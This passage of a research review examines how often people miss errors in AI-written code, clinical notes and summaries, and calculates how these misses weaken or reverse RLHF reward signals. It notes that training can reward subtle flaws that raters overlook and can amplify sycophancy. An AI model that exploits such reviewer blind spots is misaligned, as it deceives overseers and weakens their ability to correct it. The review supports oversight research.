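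The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice led physicians away from diagnoses they would otherwise have made or just failed to give them the help the other group received. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, did include people who worked without AI. On questions where the AI was wrong, both professional tutors and crowdworkers made more wrong decisions with its suggestions than without. Experience helped a little. When they saw only the AI's verdict, the tutors were wrong on these questions 66% of the time and the crowdworkers 76%.

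People can learn to discount an unreliable AI's advice, but they seem to need to be shown its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which of two answers to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for one group, right half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

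In the fifth conversation, the model argued against each student's original answer to a question they had felt unsure about. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those who had received mixed advice, and 61% of those it had misled four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Across all three groups, students were no more accurate on this question after the conversation (51% before, 47% after), but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

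When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, students no longer learned which models to trust. A model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Professional raters of AI answers seldom learn which answers were right, so their situation is closer to the one without feedback.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without AI, and to 6% when they could ask it for advice. In another experiment, the AI reduced the share of correct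 answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one helped somewhat. Those with AI then got 17% right, but they still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. The lack of such answers could be a serious loss for a rating project, because when a rater says she is unsure, the people running it have a reason to ask someone else.

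### Bad advice and missed flaws

None of these trials measured a miss rate like the one used for inserted flaws. A person who asks for advice may have no answer of her own, and her decision should be compared with the one she would have made without the advice. A reviewer has to decide whether a text contains a flaw, and she can miss it because she didn't read the sentence closely, without believing anything false about it.

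In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, a draft reply could suggest a diagnosis as well as contain a flaw. Some of the physicians who missed the child's ketoacidosis may have overlooked the symptoms, and others may have noticed them but accepted the draft's explanation.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that gave clinicians advice within the patient's record during ordinary use at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The reviewers also found 118 visits in which the tool had led clinicians to remove a risk from their original notes. It is unclear from the records alone whether the clinicians believed the harmful advice or didn't read it carefully.

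A critic model can cause both false alarms and missed errors. If a reviewer believes its report of a bug that doesn't exist, she raises a false alarm. If it lists two trivial problems and she assumes there are no others, she may miss a serious flaw that she would have found alone. The advice trials can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss flaws this way, because the AI in those trials gave a wrong answer, whereas here the critic only leaves out a flaw.

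### Flaws that the critic misses too

How much an AI critic can reduce a reviewer's miss rate depends on which flaws it finds as well as how many. Suppose a reviewer misses 40 of 100 flaws on her own, a critic misses 30, and she accepts every valid comment it makes. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 12 flaws, so her miss rate will fall from 40% to about 12%. If the critic's 30 misses are all among her 40, her miss rate will fall only to 30%. A weaker critic that misses 50 flaws but catches all 40 that she missed would reduce her miss rate to zero.

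There is some evidence that closely related models can miss different errors. McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases where their largest model for recognising altered programs was most confidently wrong, and found that critic models still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

However, some flaws are hard for nearly every model to find because nothing in the code reveals them. In March 2026, Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on AI reviewers. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug each, and each model reviewed every function five times. The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time.

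The bugs in the second set broke conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of them in every review, and a mistake in calculating start-up investors' shares in four reviews out of five. It never found the last bug, in which the code estimated interest rates between two known points using a method that bond markets don't use. The code implemented that method correctly, and in all five reviews Claude declared the calculation correct and instead questioned whether the data were in order.

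In the third experiment, Zietsman gave four AI reviewers five more bugs of this kind. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| What the bug got wrong | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
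| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code, so a reviewer who asked it for help would have received the wrong rule and no warning. Also asking Gemini would have solved that problem, but none of the four models pointed out that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis.

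These experiments are too small to give a general catch rate. Five reviews of the same function show how consistent a model is, but they test only one bug. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test the idea that models would miss them, and newer models may know some of these rules. The difference between the textbook bugs and the hardest conventions is still informative, especially because the second experiment accidentally included hints at first. The function descriptions stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. The zero for interest rates comes from the rerun without those hints.

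No people reviewed this code, so the tests can't show how often people and AI miss the same errors. A specialist in medical coding would probably recognise the diagnosis mistake at once, but a general programmer probably would not. OpenAI's contractors sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know the subject or the library involved. A critic could help them a great deal with these bugs, but would be little help if it lacked the same knowledge.

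Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run programs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

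The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so OpenAI watches these figures for signs that the reviewer is becoming less effective on the model's own work. The figures can show that its comments are becoming less useful, but if the model makes a mistake and then misses it in review, there is no comment to count. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee that the code is safe.

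## Whether the results carry over to errors models make themselves

A model's own errors may be easier or harder to notice than errors inserted on purpose. If so, miss rates for inserted errors could be a poor guide to how often people miss the errors in ordinary output.

Models' own errors could be harder or easier to catch than planted ones. Someone who alters one line of a working program leaves a single mistake with correct code around it. A model that has misread the task may get several connected things wrong, and because they all fit the same misunderstanding, no line looks out of place. But a contractor paid to fool reviewers tries to make the error subtle, which could make it harder to spot than a model's accidental one. RLHF could also make a model's errors subtle, without anyone intending it, because raters penalise only the errors they notice.

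*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of how deliberate errors differ from accidental ones, although the accidental errors came from students rather than models. Language models wrote faulty programs in imitation of student work, and annotators mistook 164 of the 196 for real student programs. They also rated the imitations as more plausible than genuine student errors, by an average of 4.27 to 3.78. But the models mostly produced textbook bugs, with faulty conditions making up 46% and mistakes at the edge of a range another 22%. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% of them fell outside the named categories. A set of inserted errors can therefore be less varied than real ones even if each looks authentic.

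Researchers use inserted errors anyway because natural ones are hard to collect. To build *Tricky²* (2026), a set of faulty programs, researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add one bug at a time from a fixed list of types. They acknowledge that natural errors would be more realistic but think collecting enough of them is infeasible, partly because records seldom show which code a model wrote.

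### Inserted bugs and bugs that raters had caught

McAleese and colleagues studied both inserted bugs and natural ones, in what appears to be the most direct comparison available. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Contractors wrote comprehensive critiques more often for these programs than for programs with inserted bugs. Raters also judged the inserted bugs more severe on average.

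Somebody had already noticed every natural bug in the comparison, so it leaves out the bugs that nobody noticed, which are probably the hardest to find. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that inserted bugs are harder to find than natural ones, or that experiments with inserted bugs overstate the miss rate.

This selection can have a large effect. Suppose people have an 80% chance of catching half of a model's errors and a 20% chance of catching the other half. They miss 50% of the errors overall. Of the errors a first rater catches, however, four fifths are the easy kind, so a second reviewer misses only 32% of them. More generally, if the chance of being caught varies from error to error,

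catch rate on errors already caught = average chance + (variance of the chance ÷ average chance)

In the example, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09, which gives 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. If an experimenter inserted bugs that matched the model's natural errors exactly, their miss rate would be 50%, and the experimenter would find them much harder to spot than the bugs already caught.

The comparison therefore shows that inserted bugs are harder to find than natural bugs people have caught, but not whether they are harder to find than natural bugs in general. The difference in severity is a little more informative. Natural bugs were included only if raters considered them serious enough to justify a low score, which should have filtered out trivial ones, and the inserted bugs were still more severe. The typical inserted bug is probably worse than the typical ChatGPT mistake, although raters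 may have missed some severe natural bugs, such as security holes.

Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' less often on natural bugs (62.8% of the time) than on inserted ones (more than 80%). Part of the drop could come from the same selection, since the natural bugs are ones that people can find, and part could come from CriticGPT's training on inserted bugs.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

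McAleese and colleagues looked for natural errors that raters had missed in ChatGPT training answers. They ran a version of CriticGPT on a large number of answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

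The two percentages do not establish a fourfold improvement in catching errors, because they describe different groups of answers. The 24% covers only answers to which the critic had objected, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The size of any improvement depends on the share of answers the critic objected to, which the paper does not give. If the critic had objected to a quarter of the answers and the rest had no serious problems, its objections would have lowered the rating of 6% of all the answers, the same share people managed without it. If it had objected to nearly all of them, the improvement would have been close to fourfold.

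A critique can also lead a reviewer to rate an answer lower than it deserves. A fairer test would take the answers the critic objected to and hide the critique from half of the reviewers.

Even so, the exercise shows that the original raters, whose ratings were used for training, missed some serious natural errors. McAleese and colleagues count hundreds. The 6% figure suggests that second raters find some of these errors even without help. Second raters miss errors too, so the true share of flawed answers could be higher than 6%, unless many of the low ratings came from raters who were merely stricter.

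Neither figure is a miss rate, because both leave out the flawed answers that the first raters caught. If the raters had called 100 answers with serious errors "flawless" and caught 100 others, they would have missed half of the flawed answers. If they had caught 900 others, they would have missed a tenth.

### Hospital summaries after a physician's edit

Physicians also leave natural errors in text they have edited. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*, ten resident physicians at NYU Langone Health edited two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's clinicians and one by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The residents read a patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to edit each summary, without being told who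 or what had written it. They had training in a quality standard that included removing confabulations, meaning hallucinations and other erroneous entries.

Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited summaries in pairs, also without being told which was which. In 52 of 200 ratings, they judged the edited physician summary freer of confabulations, though only slightly in 43 of those. They favoured the edited AI summary in 19 and saw no difference in the other 129. The edited AI summaries were clearly more complete.

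Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians short of time to make more documentation errors. The result is consistent with that, but it comes from comparing finished texts, so it doesn't show how many errors the residents removed. If the AI drafts began with four errors each and the physicians' drafts with two, and residents removed half the errors from both, the edited AI summaries would still have twice as many errors, even though residents missed the same share. Residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, which could mean that the AI drafts were better or that residents were less suspicious of them.

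The study also put reviewers under strong time pressure, which Small and colleagues say may have inflated the number of errors the residents left in the drafts. The tool was also old. Its models could not take in a whole record, so it summarised summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround, and the drafts now cite the underlying notes.

The review article *For the record* reports a more encouraging result, that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes with such an error, about one flawed note in eight was still flawed after review. But speech recognition often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which is easier to spot than a fluent false statement.

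### Counting the errors in scribe notes

Pilots of AI scribes produce a lot of text without planted errors, but they provide little evidence of how well clinicians check it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of their own drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%, and 5.3% had an error they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

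Separate data from the vendor covered 960 notes, of which physicians had left 143 completely unedited. The data do not show which of the unedited notes were faulty. About 32% of the assessed drafts had some problem, and applying that rate to the 143 would give about 46 notes signed with an error, but physicians presumably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones. The 32% is itself uncertain because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They usually assessed a draft several hours after the visit and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

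The edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes cannot replace a list of the errors in those notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Some edits corrected mistakes, such as a drug dose given as "one pump" that should have been 500 mg. Others added detail, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" or "cramping" to "cramping at night". A physician can make many edits like these and still leave a dangerous error uncorrected.

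Scripted visits make it easier to check a note against what people said. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, used scripts based on 11 real visits. Medical residents played the physician while one of two commercial scribes listened, and the residents then checked the notes for errors. They found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. Biro suggests omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to identify. The residents had just read the script aloud, so they were better placed to notice errors than a physician at the end of a clinic, but their count still excludes any errors they missed.

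Whether the results carry over also depends on what a reviewer regards as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues measured how much this matters in *One note in three* (2026). They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had a model propose errors in the 565 notes. They kept the 5,898 of its 13,678 proposals that it rated as high or medium importance. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each proposal, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

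Fox and colleagues next had the stricter reviewer judge 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, changing only its instruction. The reviewer accepted 9.3% of them when told to reject a proposal if rejecting it was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

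A miss rate calculated from such a list would change just as much. The strict instruction left 121 errors and the lenient one 1,023, including all of the first 121. If each finding counts as a separate error, a clinician who corrected 100 of the errors on the strict list and no others would have missed 17% by the strict standard and 90% by the lenient one.

Neither standard is obviously right. Two clinicians reviewed a total of 13 important proposals without knowing that the AI reviewers had rejected them, and considered all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the strict count is too low. But the clinicians agreed with nearly everything they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. Using an inserted flaw with a reference description largely avoids this problem.

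The natural errors also included some that an experimenter might not think of. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately corrected herself and chose an arm brace. Two of the scribes recorded that she had applied the splint. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published categories of scribe errors. Anyone who inserts errors from a list of known types will leave out cases like this.

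### What reverted code can reveal

Software companies also have records of which code changes someone later undid. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer went from proposing 21 changes a month to 44. By then, the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

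Over the study period, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews grew to cover about 84% of changes. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. If the decline in human review had let through much more obviously broken code, reverts should have increased, so this is decent evidence against a sudden, large drop in quality.

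It is weak evidence about how many errors reviewers missed. A flawed change ends in a revert only if it gets through review and someone later notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Roughly,

share reverted = share flawed × miss rate in review × chance that someone later undoes it

If 4% of changes are flawed, reviewers miss 50% of the flawed changes, and 50% of those missed are later reverted, then 1% of all changes are reverted. The figure is also 1% if 2.5% of changes are flawed and reviewers miss 80% of them, with the same chance of a later revert. A company that tracked only its reverts could not tell these two situations apart.

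Counts of reverts also miss errors that developers fix with a new change and errors that nobody has found. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for changes overall. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but this is a coarse check. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but their share of all changes fell because the total grew faster.

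The decline in review matters when applying results from experiments, where every item has a reviewer. If reviewers miss half of the flaws in the code they look at, and flaws are spread evenly, people miss about 56% of all flaws when they review 89% of changes and 66% when they review 68%, even if each reviewer is as good as before. Automated review would catch some of these flaws. Other organisations also reviewed less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people typically reviewed a smaller share of changes made with AI than of other changes. By June 2026, their comments per line on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of the rate for all changes in early 2024.

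### Estimating the errors nobody found

None of these observations yields a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors there were in total. The usual statistical remedy is to compare what two people find independently. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) analyses a formula suggested by the mathematician George Pólya. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same,

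total errors ≈ a × b ÷ c

Say two editors find 30 and 24 errors in a set of AI summaries, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain, and the first editor's miss rate is 25%.

The method is older than proofreading studies. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 estimate of fish numbers and applies it to any search by two or more people. The paper shows that some widely used versions of the formula often underestimate the total.

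For AI text, a more serious problem is that two readers tend to miss the same errors. If the summaries contained another 20 errors that neither editor knew enough to recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, but the first editor's true miss rate would be 50%. The formula in effect measures each reader's miss rate only on errors the other found, so it has the same bias as a test on bugs that raters have already caught. A model that makes fluent errors in specialised subjects is likely to make many that two general readers would both miss.

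Experimenters know how many flaws they inserted, so they can calculate the share that people miss. But they still have to show that these flaws resemble the errors models make themselves.

### Which findings probably transfer

The percentages are the least likely to carry over, because a miss rate depends on the mixture of errors. If reviewers miss 30% of false statements and 70% of omissions, they will miss 50% of the errors in an experiment with equal numbers of each. The two scribes Biro tested had different shares of omissions, so the same reviewers would miss 63% of one scribe's errors and 52% of the other's. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up only 23% of the errors, so the reviewers would miss 39%. Researchers could reweight their results in this way if they reported miss rates by type and had a reliable count of natural errors, but that count changes a lot with the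 instructions. The inserted errors of each type would also have to be about as subtle as the natural ones.

Flaws are also usually much more common in experiments than in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues put an error in nine out of ten mathematics solutions, while physicians in the Davis pilot found a potentially serious error in about one draft in twenty. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so miss rates in ordinary use could well be higher than in an experiment with the same flaws.

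The general finding that attentive, competent people miss a substantial share of errors is better supported, because it also appears with natural errors. In one case the figures are similar. Students in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues accepted 28% of the wrong answers that models had produced themselves, and students who checked school mathematics for Zhou and colleagues accepted between 18% and 29% of the inserted errors. The tasks and time limits differed, so the match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that inserted errors in simple reasoning are wildly unrealistic.

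Comparisons between ways of reviewing should also carry over better than absolute rates, at least in showing which way works better. Links to the source helped patients find natural hallucinations, and there is no obvious reason they would help less with inserted contradictions. Results for critic models call for more caution, because a critic trained on inserted bugs, as CriticGPT was, has an advantage in a test that uses inserted bugs.

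The reasons people miss planted errors seem likely to apply to models' own errors too. The OpenAI contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant library, and both would make a mistake harder to catch no matter who made it. Similarly, a clinician has to remember an allergy to notice that it's missing, whether a scribe left it out or a researcher deleted it.

Inserted flaws can't represent errors that nobody involved understands, because the person inserting a flaw has to know the right answer. Automatic tests can find some of these errors in code. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors competition problems where tests had exposed ChatGPT's own errors, so nobody needed to have spotted them first. But the researchers had looked for examples that people would struggle with, so the results are not typical of ChatGPT's errors either. Using such tests to find errors in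 a random sample of a model's programs would let researchers measure how often people miss natural errors, without favouring errors that people can see. The measurement would only cover errors the tests can detect. Summaries and clinical notes have no equivalent test.

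## How a miss rate changes the reward: a calculation

Reviewers influence training only through the ratings and choices they record, so the effect of a miss rate depends on how much it changes them. The calculations below use the rates from the experiment with misleading summaries, where people missed 73% of the flaws unaided and 55% with a model's critiques. They assume that these rates also apply in training, though ordinary errors may be easier to find.

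### Ratings of single answers

Assume that every answer is either sound or has exactly one flaw, and that a reviewer who reports a flaw takes D points off the rating. Let m be the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. A flawed answer then loses D(1 − m) on average. A sound answer loses Df, because reviewers sometimes object to something that is fine. On average, the flawed answer loses more by

D(1 − m − f)

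The summary experiment provides no false alarm rate, f. If f is 0.10, unaided reviewers penalise a flaw by an average of 0.17D, about a sixth of what perfect reviewers would take off. With critiques, the penalty is 0.35D, about twice as much. But if the critiques also raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 28%, the penalty would fall back to 0.17D, even though reviewers were finding many more flaws.

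The formula also assumes that a reviewer who misses the real flaw reports nothing else. This is true by definition if a miss means approving the answer. But in the summary experiment, a miss meant not naming the intended flaw, so a reviewer who missed it could still have marked the summary down for another reason. If reviewers raise false alarms on flawed answers as often as on sound ones, the difference is D(1 − m)(1 − f), or 0.24D for unaided reviewers.

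Statisticians call 1 − m − f Youden's index and usually write it as J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how J affects a model that trains on a checker's right-or-wrong marks for its answers. Assuming the checker's mistakes are random, they find that wrong answers become rarer if J is positive, as long as the model gives some right answers to begin with. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In their analysis, the size of J mainly determines how fast the share of wrong answers changes.

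The training method divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same question. If 20% of answers are flawed, the average score gap between sound and flawed answers is 2.5 standard deviations with perfect reviewers, 0.93 with assisted reviewers and 0.50 with unaided ones. Each answer checked by unaided reviewers therefore pushes the model towards sound answers about a fifth as strongly as one checked by perfect reviewers.

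### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are flawed. Unaided reviewers approve 14.6 of the 20 flawed answers and 72 of the 80 sound ones, so 17% of the answers they approve are flawed. If p is the share of all answers that are flawed, the share among approved answers is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With a miss rate of 55%, an approved answer has a 13% chance of being flawed. Approval from an unaided reviewer lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17%. Her rejections are not very reliable either, because 8 of the 13.4 answers she rejects are sound.

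If m and f are known, the reviewers' records still reveal how many answers are flawed. On average,

share reported = f + (1 − m − f) × share flawed

Here the reviewers report flaws in 13.4% of answers, and (0.134 − 0.10) / 0.17 recovers the true 20%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, uses the same relation. Experiments with inserted flaws can provide the estimate of m needed for this correction. But because the correction divides by 0.17, an error of one percentage point in the reported share changes the estimate by about six points.

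### Choices between two answers

Now suppose that raters choose between two answers instead of rating each one. Assume that one answer in a pair is sound and the other has a flaw, and that a rater who finds the flaw always picks the sound answer. If she misses it, she picks the flawed answer with probability q. The sound answer then wins with probability

1 − mq

If the two answers are equally good apart from the flaw, q is 0.5. It is higher if the flawed answer is better written, or if the flaw itself makes the answer more appealing. For instance, a summary that leaves out an awkward exception may be easier to read.

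When mq is more than one half, raters prefer the flawed answer more often than the sound one, and training on their choices rewards the flaw. This requires q to be above 0.68 at a miss rate of 73%, and above 0.91 at a miss rate of 55%. If people miss fewer than half the flaws, this can't happen under these assumptions, even if everyone who misses the flaw prefers the flawed answer.

The formula that links preferences to reward scores, which Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model, also works in reverse and turns these winning rates into scores. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins:

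score of sound answer − score of flawed answer = ln[(1 − mq) / mq]

For example, if m is 0.73 and q is 0.5, the sound answer wins 63.5% of the time. The odds are 63.5 to 36.5, or 1.74 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.74 is 0.55. Given enough comparisons, a reward model that can tell the two answers apart will learn a reward difference of about 0.55.

Developers then train the chatbot on the scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The strength of this penalty is called β. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the standard formula for the best possible result, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e raised to the power of their score difference divided by β. The last column of the table assumes that the model starts with 20% flawed answers and that β is 0.5.

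| Miss rate | q | Sound answer wins | Score difference | Flawed answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.5 | 63.5% | +0.55 | 8% |
| 55% | 0.5 | 72.5% | +0.97 | 3% |
| 73% | 0.8 | 41.6% | −0.34 | 33% |
| 55% | 0.8 | 56.0% | +0.24 | 13% |

Critiques lower the miss rate by 18 points whether q is 0.5 or 0.8. They strengthen a useful signal when q is 0.5, but when q is 0.8 they change whether training reduces flaws or adds to them.

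A developer can make up for a small score difference by weakening the penalty, but this also strengthens the effect of a reward that favours flawed answers. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the flawed share to 0.1% in the first row but raises it to 88% in the third. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters who prefer answers that agree with the user. Their average log-odds of preferring agreement determine whether the reward favours it, and training can then amplify the preference.

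Many comparisons also contain no information about flaws, because both answers are sound or both are flawed. If 20% of answers are flawed and pairs form at random, only 32% of pairs have one of each. When the flawed share falls to 5%, fewer than 10% do.

### Several raters

One remedy is to ask more people. If we assume for now that three unaided raters review the same answer and make mistakes independently, the probability that all three miss a flaw is 0.73³, or about 0.39. The benefit depends on how the developer combines their verdicts.

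| When the answer counts as flawed | Miss rate | False alarm rate | 1 − m − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater objects, working alone | 73% | 10% | 0.17 |
| At least two of three raters object | 82% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Any of three raters objects | 39% | 27% | 0.34 |

Majority voting raises the miss rate because each rater catches fewer than half the flaws. Even if each rater missed only 55% of flaws, a majority vote of three would miss 57%. Marking an answer down when any rater objects catches many more flaws, but it also gives a bad mark to more than a quarter of sound answers. A developer could also average the three ratings, which leaves the expected penalty at 0.17D but makes it vary less.

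Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that half the flaws are easy, with a miss rate of 50%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 96%. The average is still 73%, but the probability that all three raters miss a flaw rises from 0.39 to

(0.50³ + 0.96³) / 2 ≈ 0.50

Adding raters makes the contrast larger. If ten raters were independent, only 4% of flaws would get past all of them, but with this mixture 33% would. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, ten raters would also reject 65% of the sound answers.

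In the usual formula, n raters whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. The mixture of easy and hard flaws gives a correlation of about 0.27, so nine raters are worth about 2.9 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than 3.7. AI judges may be no better in this respect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about two effective votes.

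The summary experiment can't show how strongly people's misses are correlated, because Saunders and colleagues assigned only one labeller to each combination of summary and condition. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis, and they propose ways to test it. Neither pooling raters' judgments nor checking their agreement would remove a shared shift.

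### Random misses and more data

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in automatic checkers, and the distinction also works for people. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the answer contains, such as a particular word. A tired reviewer who skips every third paragraph misses flaws more or less at random, while one who never checks units makes systematic errors.

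Random misses weaken the training signal, but more data can make up for them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove this for a learner that sorts items into two classes, using labels that someone has randomly flipped at a different rate for each class. Learning is possible as long as the two rates add up to less than 1, which here means that m + f < 1. Their limit on the additional error from having finite data includes a term that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − m − f), and this error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping that term constant therefore takes

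1 / (1 − m − f)²

times as many labels. This is about 35 times as many for unaided reviewers and 8 times for assisted ones. The figures come from a mathematical bound, so they indicate how costs grow and are not a forecast for a real project.

A program trained on such labels also has to estimate the probability that a reviewer will report an answer, rather than predict the most likely verdict. Unaided reviewers report only 27% of flawed answers, so a program that predicts the most likely verdict would predict approval for every answer, however much data it had. Reviewers report 10% of sound answers and 27% of flawed ones, so an answer with an estimated probability above the midpoint of 18.5% is probably flawed. Natarajan and colleagues show how to shift the threshold like this, or correct the training objective, if the error rates are known. In practice, they tune the rates on held-out data.

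When raters choose between answers, the effect on training depends on the share of comparisons in which the wrong answer wins, here mq. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a method that trains a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. For preferences that flip at random with a known probability, they prove an upper limit on the method's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2mq) and again shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. If q is 0.5, unaided raters need about 14 times as many comparisons as perfect raters, and assisted raters about 5 times as many. If q is 0.65, unaided raters need nearly 400 times as many, because mq is then very close to one half. If mq exceeds one half, more data only reinforces the wrong preference.

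### Misses concentrated in one kind of flaw

Systematic misses can teach a reward model to prefer answers with some kinds of flaw, even when the sound answer wins most comparisons. If q is 0.6 and the miss rates are again 50% for easy flaws and 96% for hard ones, the sound answer wins 56% of comparisons overall, but 70% against easy flaws and only 42% against hard ones. A reward model that can tell the two kinds apart then learns to score the sound answer 0.85 higher than an answer with an easy flaw, but 0.31 lower than one with a hard flaw. At a 96% miss rate, q only has to exceed 0.52 for this reversal, so a slightly better writing style in the flawed answer would be enough.

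*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) provides the general theory. If the most common label for an item is the true one, noise only slows learning, by an amount that depends on how clear the majority is. If the most common label is false, some error remains no matter how many labels there are. When pairs with hard flaws make up half of all the informative pairs, no method that learns only from these choices can guarantee an error rate below 25%, which is the rate expected from getting every easy pair right and guessing at random on the rest.

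Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. When the chance of a wrong label depends on both the item and its true label, the worst-case error can't fall below a constant proportional to the average noise, however large the sample. A learner needs some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data to get past this limit. Inserted flaws can supply clean labels, but only for the kinds of flaw someone thinks to insert.

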